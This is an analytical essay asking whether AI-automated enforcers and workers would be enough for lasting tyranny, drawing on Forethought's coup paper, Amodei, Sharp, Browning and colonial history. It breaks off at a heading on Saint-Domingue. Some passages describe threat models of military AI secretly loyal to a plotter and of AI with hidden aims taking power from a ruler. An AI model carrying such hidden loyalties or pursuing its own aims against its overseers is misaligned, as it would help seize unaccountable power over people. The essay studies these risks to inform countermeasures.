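# Whether freeing rulers from the need for human cooperation would be enough for lasting tyranny

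## The argument from automated soldiers, police and workers

Tyranny is rule by one person or a small group who answer to nobody and who gravely harm or subjugate the people under them. No tyrant has ruled alone. A ruler needs soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to run the state, workers and taxpayers to pay for it, and powerful allies who could otherwise remove the ruler. Political theorists noticed centuries ago that these people can refuse, and that if enough of them do, the ruler has little power left. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that machines could do the work of all these people, which would free rulers from the limit this dependence has set on tyranny. We can call this the constraint-removal argument.

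Whether escaping that limit would be enough for a lasting tyranny is a separate and harder question. It depends partly on how much the need for human cooperation has restrained tyrants, and partly on what else might stop them.

Cooperation here means whatever a ruler needs people to do, willingly or not. A conscript who fires because he fears his sergeant cooperates as fully as a volunteer. Enforcers (soldiers, police and security officials) cooperate by obeying, and subjects by working and paying taxes. A ruler also needs the cooperation of insiders, the small circle of commanders, ministers, party leaders and financiers with enough power to help or remove him.

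### How proponents make the case

The fullest statement of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an institute that works on AI strategy. The paper starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others. They need personnel for armed force, civil servants for government and a broad workforce for economic output, and this need for so many people spreads power through a society. The paper also counts human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders among the crucial historical checks on power. An AI workforce built to obey one person would have no such reluctance. Robots could clear a square when soldiers would have refused. Strikes might achieve nothing once AI workers could keep the economy going, and the ruler could discard even the allies who had helped with the takeover.

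In *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson gave the example of officers in Ghana who took power in a coup. Dissatisfaction became so widespread that they ended up handing power back to a more democratic government. The country could not function well without the cooperation of the rest of society. Davidson suggested that, with sufficiently powerful AI, a junta in that position might simply replace the people who refused to cooperate.

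The Forethought paper expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law, and does not expect them to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But it warns that leaders have both the motive and the authority to push for obedience to themselves, that engineers will find it hard to specify what a machine should do when orders and law conflict, and that a crisis would cut scrutiny short. In one of its scenarios, officials buy AI-controlled robots during a stand-off with a rival power and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

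The argument that a takeover is possible does not require a wholly robotic army either. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out, and Davidson told Filan that a plotter could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. But this argument is only about seizing power. A ruler who took the capital this way would still need people or machines to run the ports and collect taxes the following year.

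Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They think AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. They cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress before they match people at every task.

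Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can act through existing machines or through robots it helps to design. Forethought assumes robot soldiers from the outset, whereas Amodei treats them as a likely product of powerful AI. He notes that most of the drones in use in Ukraine when he wrote were not fully autonomous. His central claim is that present-day autocracies can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out orders, and humans often have limits to their inhumanity. AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits. His greatest fear about autonomous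 weapons is that they would leave too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to operate a drone army without anyone else's consent.

Two other tools on Amodei's list, AI surveillance and AI propaganda, would keep the people a ruler needs compliant rather than replace them. Surveillance could compile a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda could shape a person's opinions over years. A regime that relied mainly on these tools would still depend on human cooperation, though it would have less reason to fear losing it.

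The argument can also work without anyone plotting to seize power. Governments, markets and security forces serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human participation. If AI did the work, they would lose one of their reasons to serve the public. A police force that no longer recruits from the town it patrols, for example, has less reason to care what the town thinks of it. People's loss of economic influence would also reduce their influence over politics and culture, perhaps irreversibly. Hadshar makes the economic part of this argument in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours: AI systems could displace human workers and leave most people with much less economic and political power. Amodei likewise argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole. These versions explain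 how people might lose their leverage, but not how a tyrant would arise. People without leverage could still have a benign government, in which case they would be in danger but not yet tyrannised.

### The premises

To get from these observations to the conclusion that automation would be enough for lasting tyranny, one needs five premises:

1. Rulers depend on cooperation.
2. That dependence is what limits tyranny.
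3. AI can replace the people who cooperate.
4. With those people replaced, no other constraint would bind.
5. Rulers freed in this way would choose tyranny, and could keep it.

The published case is mostly about rulers' dependence on other people and how AI could end it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue at length that rulers need people, that this need restrains them, and that leaders could plausibly get hold of AI that removes it. They assume that sufficiently capable AI will exist, which many researchers and industry leaders thought plausible within five or ten years. They say much less about what else might restrain a ruler. Amodei considers nuclear deterrence and rival powers and finds neither reassuring. Davidson mentioned to Filan that a president with a robot army would still find it useful for people to see the presidency as legitimate, and that a ruler who relied on AI with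 hidden aims of its own might lose power to it. Either of these could still constrain a ruler who had automated everything.

Davidson gave Filan a simple account of what freed rulers would do: people want power, some of them will have the chance to take it, and afterwards they "just hang onto control". The Forethought report similarly claims that coup leaders "could potentially stay in power indefinitely" by using AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. These worries are reasonable, and they may be enough for a report meant to get countermeasures adopted. But they are not arguments that rulers would generally choose tyranny, or that a tyrannical regime would outlast its founder.

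The later premises are also the ones other writers dispute. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) forecasts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It argues that a regime cannot jail or frighten an AI agent, so machines are not loyal in the human sense, and that the same automation would leave the regime with a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, accepts that dictators have always needed censors, police and bureaucrats, but expects them to depend instead on a few engineers whose work they cannot judge.

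The second and fourth premises use the economic idea of a binding constraint. This is the limit that actually stops someone from going further, so they can do more only if it is relaxed. If a bakery has four bakers and one oven, and the bakers spend half the morning waiting for the oven, then the oven is the binding constraint. The bakery could make much more bread with a second oven but no more with a fifth baker.

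The bakery also shows why the fourth premise does not follow from the second. A second oven raises output only until the bakers cannot keep up. Likewise, if dependence on people is what has limited tyrants, removing it would let them go further, but only until they reached the next limit, which may be far off or close. The second premise could also be false. If tyrants have usually been able to get all the cooperation they wanted, by paying for it or frightening people into it, then cooperation was like the spare baker, and replacing it with machines would change less than the argument's proponents expect.

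A condition is sufficient if it guarantees the result. Power is necessary for a lamp to shine, but it isn't sufficient, because the bulb may have burned out or the switch may be off. Similarly, evidence that the need for human cooperation has restrained tyrants does not show that freeing rulers from that need would be enough for lasting tyranny.

Tyranny, as defined at the start, combines unaccountable power with grave harm, and either can exist without the other. A headmaster who beats and starves his boarders, and whom no governor, inspector or parent can hold to account, runs a small tyranny. He would be accountable for the same cruelty if the governors could dismiss him. If nobody can dismiss him but he treats the children well, he has a tyrant's power and does no grave harm with it. Automation most directly affects whether a ruler is accountable. How a ruler uses unaccountable power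 depends on the ruler, so the fifth premise has to include a claim about motive.

A regime is entrenched if it can survive the shocks that normally end regimes, including the death of the ruler. Long rule is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment, since a dictatorship can last for decades and still collapse when the dictator dies. A regime that has already survived its founder's death and other major shocks is probably entrenched.

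### Possible, likelier, guaranteed

People who discuss AI and tyranny often don't distinguish between the claims that automation would make lasting tyranny possible, more likely, or guaranteed. Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that lasting tyranny is possible takes only one coherent route to it, which Forethought's scenarios are meant to provide. Showing that automation makes it more likely requires comparing the chances with and without automation. Automation would guarantee it only if there were no exceptions among rulers who had automated their enforcers, officials and workers.

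Almost everything in print belongs to the first two kinds. Even *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post that makes a strong claim about durability, says only that AI "could" produce states "more stable and totalitarian than any previous ones". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar go further, arguing that AI makes a seizure of power by a small group much more likely, though they think countermeasures begun now could reduce the risk to very low levels. Amodei disclaims "certainty or even likelihood" for his whole essay. His one unqualified claim is that AI-enabled autocracies would not have the old limits, but this concerns the conscience of the people who carry out orders and does not settle whether other limits would remain.

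Countermeasures such as rules about who commands military AI and audits for hidden loyalties are meant to keep a would-be tyrant from acquiring automated force. They do not settle whether such force would be enough for lasting tyranny if a ruler did acquire it, and someone could be optimistic about prevention and still think it would be.

Automated force could make lasting tyranny much more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's chance of falling under lasting tyranny in a given century is 1% without automated force and 20% with it. That twentyfold increase would justify a great deal of alarm, yet the country would still escape lasting tyranny four times out of five. A single convincing case of a ruler who could do without people's cooperation and was still stopped would therefore disprove the guarantee, but it would barely weaken the case for alarm.

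### Testing the other constraints

The fourth premise is that nothing else would constrain the ruler. Checking it means considering each of the other possible constraints: rival insiders, the people who control the AI systems, legitimacy (some identifiable group's belief that the ruler has a right to rule), foreign states, and the ruler's own errors and motives. Three questions matter for each.

A constraint counts as having bound rulers in the past only if it stopped tyrants, or visibly changed what they did, when they were not already short of soldiers or money. The presence of a hostile neighbour or a disloyal general proves little if the ruler went on doing as they liked. Constraints that automation would itself create, such as reliance on the engineers who maintain the machines, have no historical record, so they have to be judged by the nearest precedent, with somewhat less confidence.

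Some checks on a ruler depend on human cooperation and would not survive automation. A general strike is plainly one of these, because it works by withdrawing subjects' labour, which would have no effect once machines did the work. Loss of legitimacy is harder to classify. It may bring a government down only because police stop coming to work, in which case it also depends on human cooperation, and a robot police force would remove the threat. If it works another way, for instance by sapping the ruler's own will to continue, it might survive automation.

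A palace coup that replaces a dictator with a general may change nothing for the subjects. If control of the automated forces passes intact to whoever wins, tyranny could last for generations despite frequent coups. Such coups would refute the idea that automation makes a ruler safe, but they would leave the people being ruled no better off.

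## What rulers need from their enforcers and subjects

The claim that rulers depend on cooperation goes back at least to *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (1576), in which the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie asks how one man can mistreat a hundred thousand people who would not even need to fight to overcome him. His answer is that thousands of people profit from the tyrant's rule and keep everyone else in line. He thought that four or five people protect a tyrant, rather than cavalry, infantry or weapons. These few have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred more profit under them, and the six hundred in turn promote six thousand and give them provinces to govern.

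In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described this dependence in more general terms in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He reasoned that because the governed always have force on their side, their governors have nothing to support them but opinion. By opinion he meant people's belief that they benefit from the government, and their beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. He argued that fear could not be the foundation, because a tyrant's own bodily strength reaches only a small way, and the rest of his power depends on what people think or presume others think. A guard who hates the emperor will still obey him if he expects the guard beside him to cut him down for refusing, and that guard may be obeying for the same reason.

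Hume also observed that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, against their inclinations. But he had to lead the soldiers who kept him in power, his Mamluks or Praetorian Guard, "like men, by their opinion".

Hume's reasoning depends on two facts about human bodies. The many are stronger than the few, and one man can overpower only the people near him. An army of machines that reliably obeyed one person would make both facts irrelevant. This is the constraint-removal argument in Hume's terms, and it applies first to the guards and only then to the subjects.

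### Sharp's six sources of power

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this old idea into a theory of how unarmed people can bring down governments. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power and argues that all of them depend on obedience:

- **Authority** is the extent to which subjects accept the ruler's right to command. They supply it by believing in it, and Sharp thinks the ruler's power begins to disintegrate when they stop.
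- **Human resources** are the people who obey, cooperate or give special help. What matters is how many there are, what share of the population they make up and how they are organised.
- **Skills and knowledge** belong to those same people. A ruler who has lost his engineers and tax clerks has also lost what they know.
- **Intangible factors** include habits of obedience and a shared faith, ideology or sense of mission.
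- **Material resources** are property, money, natural resources, transport, communications and the economy as a whole, which runs only because many people contribute to it.
- **Sanctions** are the punishments a ruler can inflict on subjects or use against other rulers. They need police and soldiers willing to inflict them, and they work only if the people punished become willing to obey again.

Sharp argued that a ruler cannot secure cooperation by force alone. Loyal police can punish a disobedient section of the public, but something other than punishment has to keep the police loyal. Punishment may also fail to restore obedience, just as danger may fail to make soldiers retreat. And the more closely a ruler tries to control people's lives, the more helpers he needs. Sharp thought a ruler's power was a fragile structure of relationships, since the ruler has no more power in his own body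 and mind than anyone else. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980), he compared the usual picture of that power to a granite mountain that only an explosion could shift.

Sharp used "consent" very broadly. Kate McGuinness points out in her feminist critique, *Gene Sharp's theory of power* (1993), that he counted even submission out of terror as consent, on the grounds that the person has chosen to submit rather than suffer. This makes it nearly true by definition that every ruler with human subordinates rules by consent. It also means we can infer little from consent in Sharp's sense about how free people are to refuse.

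Sharp argued that a ruler's dependence on his subjects restrains him only if disobedience is widespread and continues in the face of punishment. That takes organizations that can act independently of the state, such as churches, unions, towns and professional associations. Where a ruler has destroyed or captured them, he can deal with his subjects one at a time, and his power is most likely to be uncontrolled, a condition Sharp associated with tyranny. So a tyrant might depend on his subjects for everything and still do as he liked, because they could not act together to withhold their cooperation.

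### Hierarchies and markets

Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who also writes about nonviolence, is the most sympathetic of Sharp's critics. In an essay also called *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Martin (1989) objects that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out most of its structure. Nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates, and so is both a ruler and a subject. The division also fits capitalism poorly. Workers could in principle leave a factory and set up production somewhere else, but in practice the police would evict them from someone else's property and the company would hire replacements.

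Martin returned to the problem in *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, his 2010 entry for The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace. He finds it unclear what withdrawing consent from capitalist rulers would involve. People might have to give up owning property, stop buying from large corporations, or resist the states that protect private property. He also thinks Sharp's account works best where there is an obvious oppressor, as in the kind of regime at issue here.

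His objection therefore shows why a tyrant can usually manage without any particular person, but not that a tyrant could manage without people altogether. A ministry needs clerks, but if one refuses to stamp a deportation order, the clerk at the next desk can stamp it. The workers who might strike together are divided by pay, skill, sex and ethnicity, and the regime may have won some of them over with favours or implicated them in its crimes.

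Martin adds that people's practical ability to withdraw support depends partly on technology. A community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out against an aggressor longer than one that relies on outside supplies. Subjects can also depend on their ruler, and a population that relies on the state for electricity and food may give way before the ruler does.

### Rulers who do not need their victims

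Some critics deny that a ruler must depend on the people he oppresses. McGuinness takes up two examples from Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer, who reviewed Sharp's work in 1975. In the first, a ruler who wants a thinly populated territory for its land or resources, not its people, can kill or displace the inhabitants. In the second, an occupier brings enough manpower to control a densely populated country without local help. Lipsitz and Kritzer cite Norway in the Second World War, where they say the occupier needed only one soldier for every ten inhabitants.

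Members of a research group on nonviolence who discussed McGuinness's article with her found more recent cases. Howard Clark said that the Albanians of Kosovo, about 90% of its population, were refusing to cooperate with Serbian rulers who did not need their cooperation. Walter Stein pointed to Bosnia and Rwanda. During the Cold War, he said, people could assume that a Soviet occupier would want to make converts, and so would have something to lose by behaving abominably. An army engaged in ethnic cleansing does not want converts. It wants the inhabitants gone, so they cannot put pressure on it by refusing to work.

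Martin replies that this criticism misreads Sharp. A ruler who kills the people who defy him still needs police, soldiers, prison guards and executioners, and people to feed, clothe and arm them. The ruler's power depends partly on their consent, and if they withdraw it, Martin writes, that power "evaporates". He had made the same reply in 1989 to Koen Koch, who argued that modern states concentrate so many sources of power that losing popular support would have little effect on them.

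The reply is correct, but making it means conceding a great deal. McGuinness observes that when a ruler's own supporters desert him, the victims have not withdrawn anything. They may benefit from the desertion, but they cannot directly cause it. Michael Randle, who defended Sharp in the discussion, also accepted that non-cooperation alone would not be enough against an invader who did not need the victims' cooperation. He thought the victims could still try to break up the group coercing them.

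Sharp described one way this might happen, political jiu-jitsu, in which brutality against peaceful people causes outrage that costs the ruler support. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a similar process for victims whom their oppressor neither needs nor regards as fellow human beings. They can seek sympathisers closer to the oppressor, who may in turn influence people closer still, until the chain reaches someone the oppressor needs.

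The word "cooperation" can hide the difference between two kinds of dependence. A ruler depends on his subjects when he wants something from them, such as work, taxes or belief. He depends on agents to carry out his orders, whatever he wants done. A ruler who wants an empty valley needs nothing from its inhabitants, but he depends heavily on the men he sends to clear it. Ruling people without their consent can even increase his need for agents. At the ratio Lipsitz and Kritzer give for Norway, an occupier would need five million soldiers to hold a country of fifty million.

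A ruler who lives off his subjects' taxes would have to replace the workforce with machines before he could stop caring whether people worked, while a ruler who wanted to destroy a minority would need to replace only the men with guns and the people who supply them. Victims of such a ruler have always had to rely on somebody on the other side refusing, and machines would remove many of the people who might. Automation would therefore matter soonest for people whom a ruler already has no use for, provided that those it replaced would sometimes have refused.

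### Would the enforcers refuse?

Amodei claims that present-day autocracies are limited by their need for human agents, whose scruples often restrict what they will do. Martin's reply to Sharp's critics supports the claim that rulers need human agents. Whether those agents' scruples limit rulers depends on how enforcers behave, and the historian Christopher Browning has studied one group of them in unusual detail.

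*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning 1991) draws on the interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men that took part in the murder of Poland's Jews. West German investigators questioned them in the 1960s and early 1970s. The battalion's men were unlikely killers. Most came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazified cities in Germany, and from a working class whose political culture had been anti-Nazi. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up with moral standards other than those of the Nazis. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

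On 13 July 1942 the battalion arrived at the village of Józefów with orders to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the task with tears in his eyes and then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward, bringing the total to between 2% and 3% of the battalion.

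More men dropped out once the killing started. Several asked a sergeant for other duties, and he put them on guard along the road. Some stayed by the trucks and tried to look busy. One man shot an old woman and could not go on, and another reached the fourth round before he ran into the forest and vomited. Others deliberately fired past their victims, and officers who noticed sent some of them away. Most of the men continued until dusk, by which time they had killed some 1,500 people.

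In *Ordinary Men*, excerpted in *The Montréal Review* in 2024, Browning estimates that perhaps 10%, and certainly no more than 20%, of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 did not become killers. Nearly all the rest were horrified and disgusted, at least at first, but killed anyway. So counting the people who would be appalled by an order will greatly overestimate how many would refuse it.

Fear of severe punishment does not explain why so many obeyed. Browning writes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians brought the dire punishment that defendants called inevitable. At Józefów the penalties were mostly petty. One man who had not joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion. The first man to step forward and refuse went on almost every operation against partisans, but his officers left him out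 of the hunts for Jews in hiding. Buchmann, a reserve lieutenant who had refused on the eve of the massacre to help shoot women and children, later asked for a transfer and went home to Hamburg, where he became adjutant to the city's police president and was promoted. But officers could be vindictive. One assigned a man to a firing squad because he had not yet shot anyone.

The refusals did not save the village. Browning knows of no other case in which a commander so openly invited his men not to take part, but he concludes that the offer made no difference, because the battalion killed the people it had orders to kill. Trapp had more men than he needed. Even if a fifth of the battalion had refused at the outset, some 400 men would still have been available.

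The men's distress did affect how the killing continued. In most later operations, the battalion rounded people up and put them on trains to the death camp at Treblinka, where others killed them out of sight. Auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps, mainly Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians, usually did the most brutal work in the ghettos. The policemen later spoke of these operations with detachment, and many said they had only stood in the cordon. Relieving the policemen may not have been the main purpose of these arrangements, since the death camps were already operating. But the arrangements had much of the effect Amodei fears from machines, because they made the consciences of several hundred policemen matter less, and the camps themselves needed very few staff.

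### Conscience, interest and comrades

It is hard to say how many of the refusals were acts of conscience. Most of the men who did not shoot told their comrades they were too weak to kill, and avoided suggesting they were too good to. This may have been tact, a way to hide a moral objection, or the truth. Buchmann is the clearest moral objector, and he disapproved openly. Yet shortly before he left Poland, when Trapp was not there to protect him, the local Security Police ordered him to lead his men to a shooting, and he did.

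Buchmann and another man who had refused both said they did not care about promotion in the police because they had businesses or trades to go back to. The captains who stayed were young career officers. Browning notes that Buchmann may have stressed careers partly to avoid condemning his former colleagues in court, but the other man had no such reason. Their accounts suggest that people are more likely to act on their scruples when refusing would harm them less. A tyrant can therefore guard against scruples without machines, by recruiting people who have nowhere else to go.

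Loyalty to comrades mostly favoured obedience. The battalion had to carry out the shooting, so each man who stepped out left more of it to the others and risked becoming an outcast in a hostile country, with nobody else to turn to. Sympathy with the victims sometimes weakened obedience. One policeman asked to stop after discovering that his second victim was a German Jew, a mother from Kassel with her daughter. Several others also remembered meeting Jews from Hamburg and Bremen that day, but the killing continued.

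Browning compares the massacre with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which give some idea of how much circumstances matter. A scientist told volunteers to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a man who was in fact an actor. About two-thirds went to the maximum when they could hear his cries. The share fell to 40% when they could also see him, and to 30% when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. Nearly all volunteers obeyed when they did only a subsidiary task while someone else gave the shocks. In another version, actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and 90% of the real volunteers stopped with them.

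Milgram's volunteers faced no threat, and he assured them that the shocks would do no permanent damage, so these percentages do not apply to soldiers. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful. People obeyed more readily when they were further from the victim, which suggests a ruler could overcome many scruples by giving each person a small, remote task. Remotely piloted weapons might make this possible long before anyone builds a fully autonomous army. The effect of other people's refusal suggests that disobedience spreads, much as each of Hume's guards acts on what he presumes the others think. A commander can lose a battalion if twelve men who refuse persuade the rest to join them, whereas he can usually manage without those twelve alone.

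At Józefów, some men refused out of conscience, but the order was still carried out. One battalion can't show how often enforcers refuse in general. These men were killing foreigners in wartime, after years of propaganda against their victims, and they may have been much less willing to fire on a crowd from their own city. The evidence also comes from suspects and witnesses in criminal investigations, who had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so the true share of refusers was, if anything, lower. On the other hand, refusal had milder consequences for these men than it would have had in most units, and the killing was about as inhumane as an order can be. If scruples reliably limited repression, they should have had some visible effect on the outcome here.

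This counts against Amodei's claim as a general rule but leaves room for a weaker version. Enforcers' scruples may limit what a ruler can do to people the enforcers regard as their own, and they may matter a great deal when many refuse together, as in uprisings where troops have changed sides. They may also deter rulers in a way that Browning's method cannot detect. A ruler who expects his garrison to refuse an order will probably not give it, which leaves no refusals for a historian to count. Automation would free such a ruler to give the order even if his soldiers had never disobeyed him.

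## Small minorities that ruled large populations by force

Some rulers have governed people who outnumbered them many times over and wanted them gone. If such rulers could keep power for generations, tyrants did not need the goodwill of the majority, and machines that made it unnecessary would change little. Well-known cases include Sparta, British India, apartheid South Africa and the French colony of Saint-Domingue. These cases are famous partly because the rulers lasted, which makes them a poor guide to how often such minorities succeed.

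All four regimes lived off the people they ruled, and in that sense depended on them completely. But needing the majority's cooperation constrained the rulers only if they had trouble getting as much of it as they wanted.

### Sparta and the helots

Sparta, the strongest military power in Greece for much of the sixth and fifth centuries BC, lived off the helots, a subject people tied to the land. They made up most of the population of Laconia, the region around Sparta, and of Messenia, across the mountains to the west. Their total number is unknown. The best evidence comes from the Greek historian Herodotus, who wrote that 5,000 Spartan citizens marched to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC with seven helots each. Although this ratio describes one army on one campaign, it suggests that citizens were a small minority. Herodotus put the total number of citizen men at about 8,000, and it shrank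 over the following century. Sparta crushed a great Messenian revolt in the seventh century BC, at a date historians dispute, and held Messenia for nearly three more centuries, until a Theban army freed it in 369 BC.

Because helots grew their food, Spartan citizens did no farm work and could train for war all their lives, and the army they formed kept the helots at work. The Spartans took care to keep weapons out of helots' hands. Sparta's magistrates declared war on the helots every year, so that killing one would not count as murder. Young Spartans served in the Krypteia, which some ancient writers describe as a band that murdered helots by night and others as an endurance course. The historian Thucydides says the Spartans once invited the helots to pick out the men who had served best in war, as if to free them. The helots chose about 2,000, who then disappeared. If the story is true,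 the offer helped the Spartans find the men most likely to lead a revolt.

Sparta's army also included free men from the surrounding towns, who had no vote in the city. In 399 BC a man named Cinadon, who was not a full citizen, plotted to overthrow the citizens. The historian Xenophon writes that Cinadon showed a recruit the marketplace, where about forty citizens stood among more than four thousand other people. The recruit informed on him, and the magistrates arrested the plotters before they could act.

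The helots' numbers restrained the Spartans mostly in foreign policy. The Spartans were wary of sending their army far from home, and a treaty of 421 BC obliged Athens to help them if the helots rebelled. There is little sign that the danger made the Spartans treat the helots less harshly.

### British India

The British in India were a far smaller minority. According to Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*, an essay very hostile to British rule, 168,000 Britons lived among nearly 300 million people in India in 1931. Of those Britons, 60,000 served in the army and police, or one for every 5,000 Indians. Lipsitz and Kritzer gave a ratio of one soldier to ten inhabitants for occupied Norway. At that ratio, holding India would have taken 30 million soldiers, more men than Britain had.

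Britain relied on Indians to do most of the work of ruling India. The British historian Ronald Robinson built a general theory on this kind of dependence. In 1972 he argued that a handful of European governors had managed to manipulate the varied societies of Africa and Asia because local people collaborated with them. According to Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues in *Cooperation and Empire*, Robinson thought this collaboration helped to create, preserve and finally dissolve empires.

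Local people who collaborated with colonial rulers had their own reasons. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a state in southern India, worked with the British on condition that they supply troops he could use against his Indian rivals. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose forefathers had served the Mughal Empire and the rulers of Bengal, offered the British his services in the 1770s, although he could see their officials draining Bengal's wealth. A colonial power could therefore recruit people who expected its rule to harm their own society.

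In the early twentieth century, according to Open Magazine, the government of British India employed 8,000 British officers and 130,000 Indians, or sixteen Indians for every Briton. The Indians together earned under £3.3 million, about £25 each, while the British officers averaged more than £1,700. Replacing all the Indians with Britons at British pay would have raised the wage bill from £17 million to about £240 million. The British did keep most of the senior posts. At the start of 1934, the All-India Services, the upper ranks of the administration, had 2,115 Europeans and 1,256 Indians, according to Hansard (1935), the record of British parliamentary debates. But an officer aged 24 might have a million people in his district, and he could not have taxed or policed them without Indian clerks and constables.

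British rule in India depended even more on Indian soldiers. By 1857 British forces there included about 200,000 sepoys (Indian infantrymen) and 38,000 Britons, according to Macmillan's *The Evolution of British Rule*. British rule came closest to collapse that year, when most of the Indian troops in the Bengal Army, the largest of three regional armies, mutinied and much of northern India rebelled. Many historians treat the mutineers as peasants who shared their villages' grievances. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues that the main cause of the mutiny was the soldiers' own conditions of service and that civilians would almost certainly not have rebelled if the army had not mutinied first.

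British rule in India survived the 1857 rebellion partly because other Indians fought for it. Marston, in *The Indian Army and the End of the Raj*, describes how the British raised eighteen new regiments in the Punjab, which they had conquered only in the previous decade, and had more than 50,000 loyal men under arms there. High-caste sepoys had regarded the Sikhs of the Punjab as unclean and resented serving beside them. Such divisions let the British use one recently defeated people to put down another.

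The British then reorganised the army to keep its parts from uniting against them. Many members of the commission that planned the changes favoured "divide and rule". Recruiters took fewer men from the castes they blamed for the mutiny and more Gurkhas from Nepal, whom they thought loyal. The government also brought in more British troops. According to Hansard (1930), the proportions set in 1859 were one British soldier to two Indians in the Bengal Army and one to three in the Madras and Bombay armies. In 1880, according to the encyclopedia article *British Raj*, the standing army had 66,000 British and 130,000 Indian soldiers, or about one to two. Indian princes had another 350,000 men, so in total there were about seven Indian soldiers for every British one. In 1930 the army had one British soldier to 2.4 Indians.

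The Arms Act of 1878 required most Indians to get a licence to own a gun but exempted Europeans. But the British also made concessions, as when Queen Victoria promised in 1858 not to interfere with her Indian subjects' religion. The need for cooperation from local soldiers changed what the rulers did, as we would expect if that need limited their power.

The loyalty of Indian troops still worried the British at the end of their rule. Marston quotes a letter of December 1945 in which Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, wrote that an armed insurrection "would not be an insoluble problem" if the Indian Army did its duty, but that the situation would be very different if it did not. Attlee also told his chiefs of staff that Britain lacked the force to reconquer India, and he doubted that the Indian troops would stay loyal. The army held together even during the massacres of 1947, when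 India and Pakistan became independent, but Attlee had to allow for the possibility that it would not.

Bührer and colleagues concede that Robinson's thesis may have been partly a truism. Sharp's broad notion of consent has the same problem. They add that cooperation and coercion were often closely linked, because a colonial state that failed to get cooperation usually tried to enforce it by violence. But Robinson also claimed that empires fall when they run out of useful collaborators, and that could be false. As an example, Bührer and colleagues describe how colonial states replaced chiefs with bureaucrats in the late nineteenth century and so lost touch with their subjects, which became one of the main causes of the states' downfall. The chiefs had supplied knowledge and authority as well as labour. A ruler who replaced local officials with machines might make the same mistake, unless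 the machines were better than bureaucrats at finding out what people thought.

### Apartheid South Africa

South Africa's white minority was much larger. In 1960 about three million of the country's 16 million people were white, or roughly one in five. After white voters elected the National Party in 1948, it turned existing segregation into the system of racial law called apartheid, which lasted until 1994, when the country held its first election open to all adults. In 1960 the police force had fewer than 30,000 members for the whole country, and roughly half of them were black.

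The government relied heavily on controlling where people could live. It set aside about 13% of the land as "homelands" for black Africans, who were more than two-thirds of the population, and ran these areas largely through chiefs and officials who owed it their positions. It divided Africans among the homelands by ethnic group, and treated people of mixed race and people of Indian descent separately and somewhat better. Black Africans over sixteen had to carry a reference book, or pass, showing whether they had permission to be in a town and who employed them. Police could arrest anyone whose pass was missing or not in order.

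This made it dangerous to strike. A worker who lost his job could also lose the right to stay in the city, and the police could send him to a homeland he might barely know. Employers could replace him with someone from the homelands, where work was scarce. The state needed fewer soldiers on the streets because officials could threaten a family's home and income through paperwork.

The South African government also used violence as a warning to others. On 21 March 1960 police at Sharpeville fired on a crowd protesting against the pass laws and killed 69 people. Within weeks the government had banned the two main African political organisations, and over the next few years it imprisoned or drove abroad most of their leaders. Large-scale open resistance did not return until the 1970s. This fits Sharp's argument that subjects can use their power only through organisations that the ruler does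 not control. White men had to do military service, and few Africans could legally own a gun.

South Africa is also the clearest evidence that rulers could be constrained by their need for subjects' labour. The planners of apartheid wanted fewer Africans in the cities, but white employers needed workers there, and the black urban population kept growing. The government abolished the pass laws in 1986, and in the 1990s the National Party negotiated its departure from power while the security forces still obeyed it. Even so, for decades the need for labour limited how far whites could separate themselves from black people but did not end white rule.

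### When numbers prevailed in Saint-Domingue

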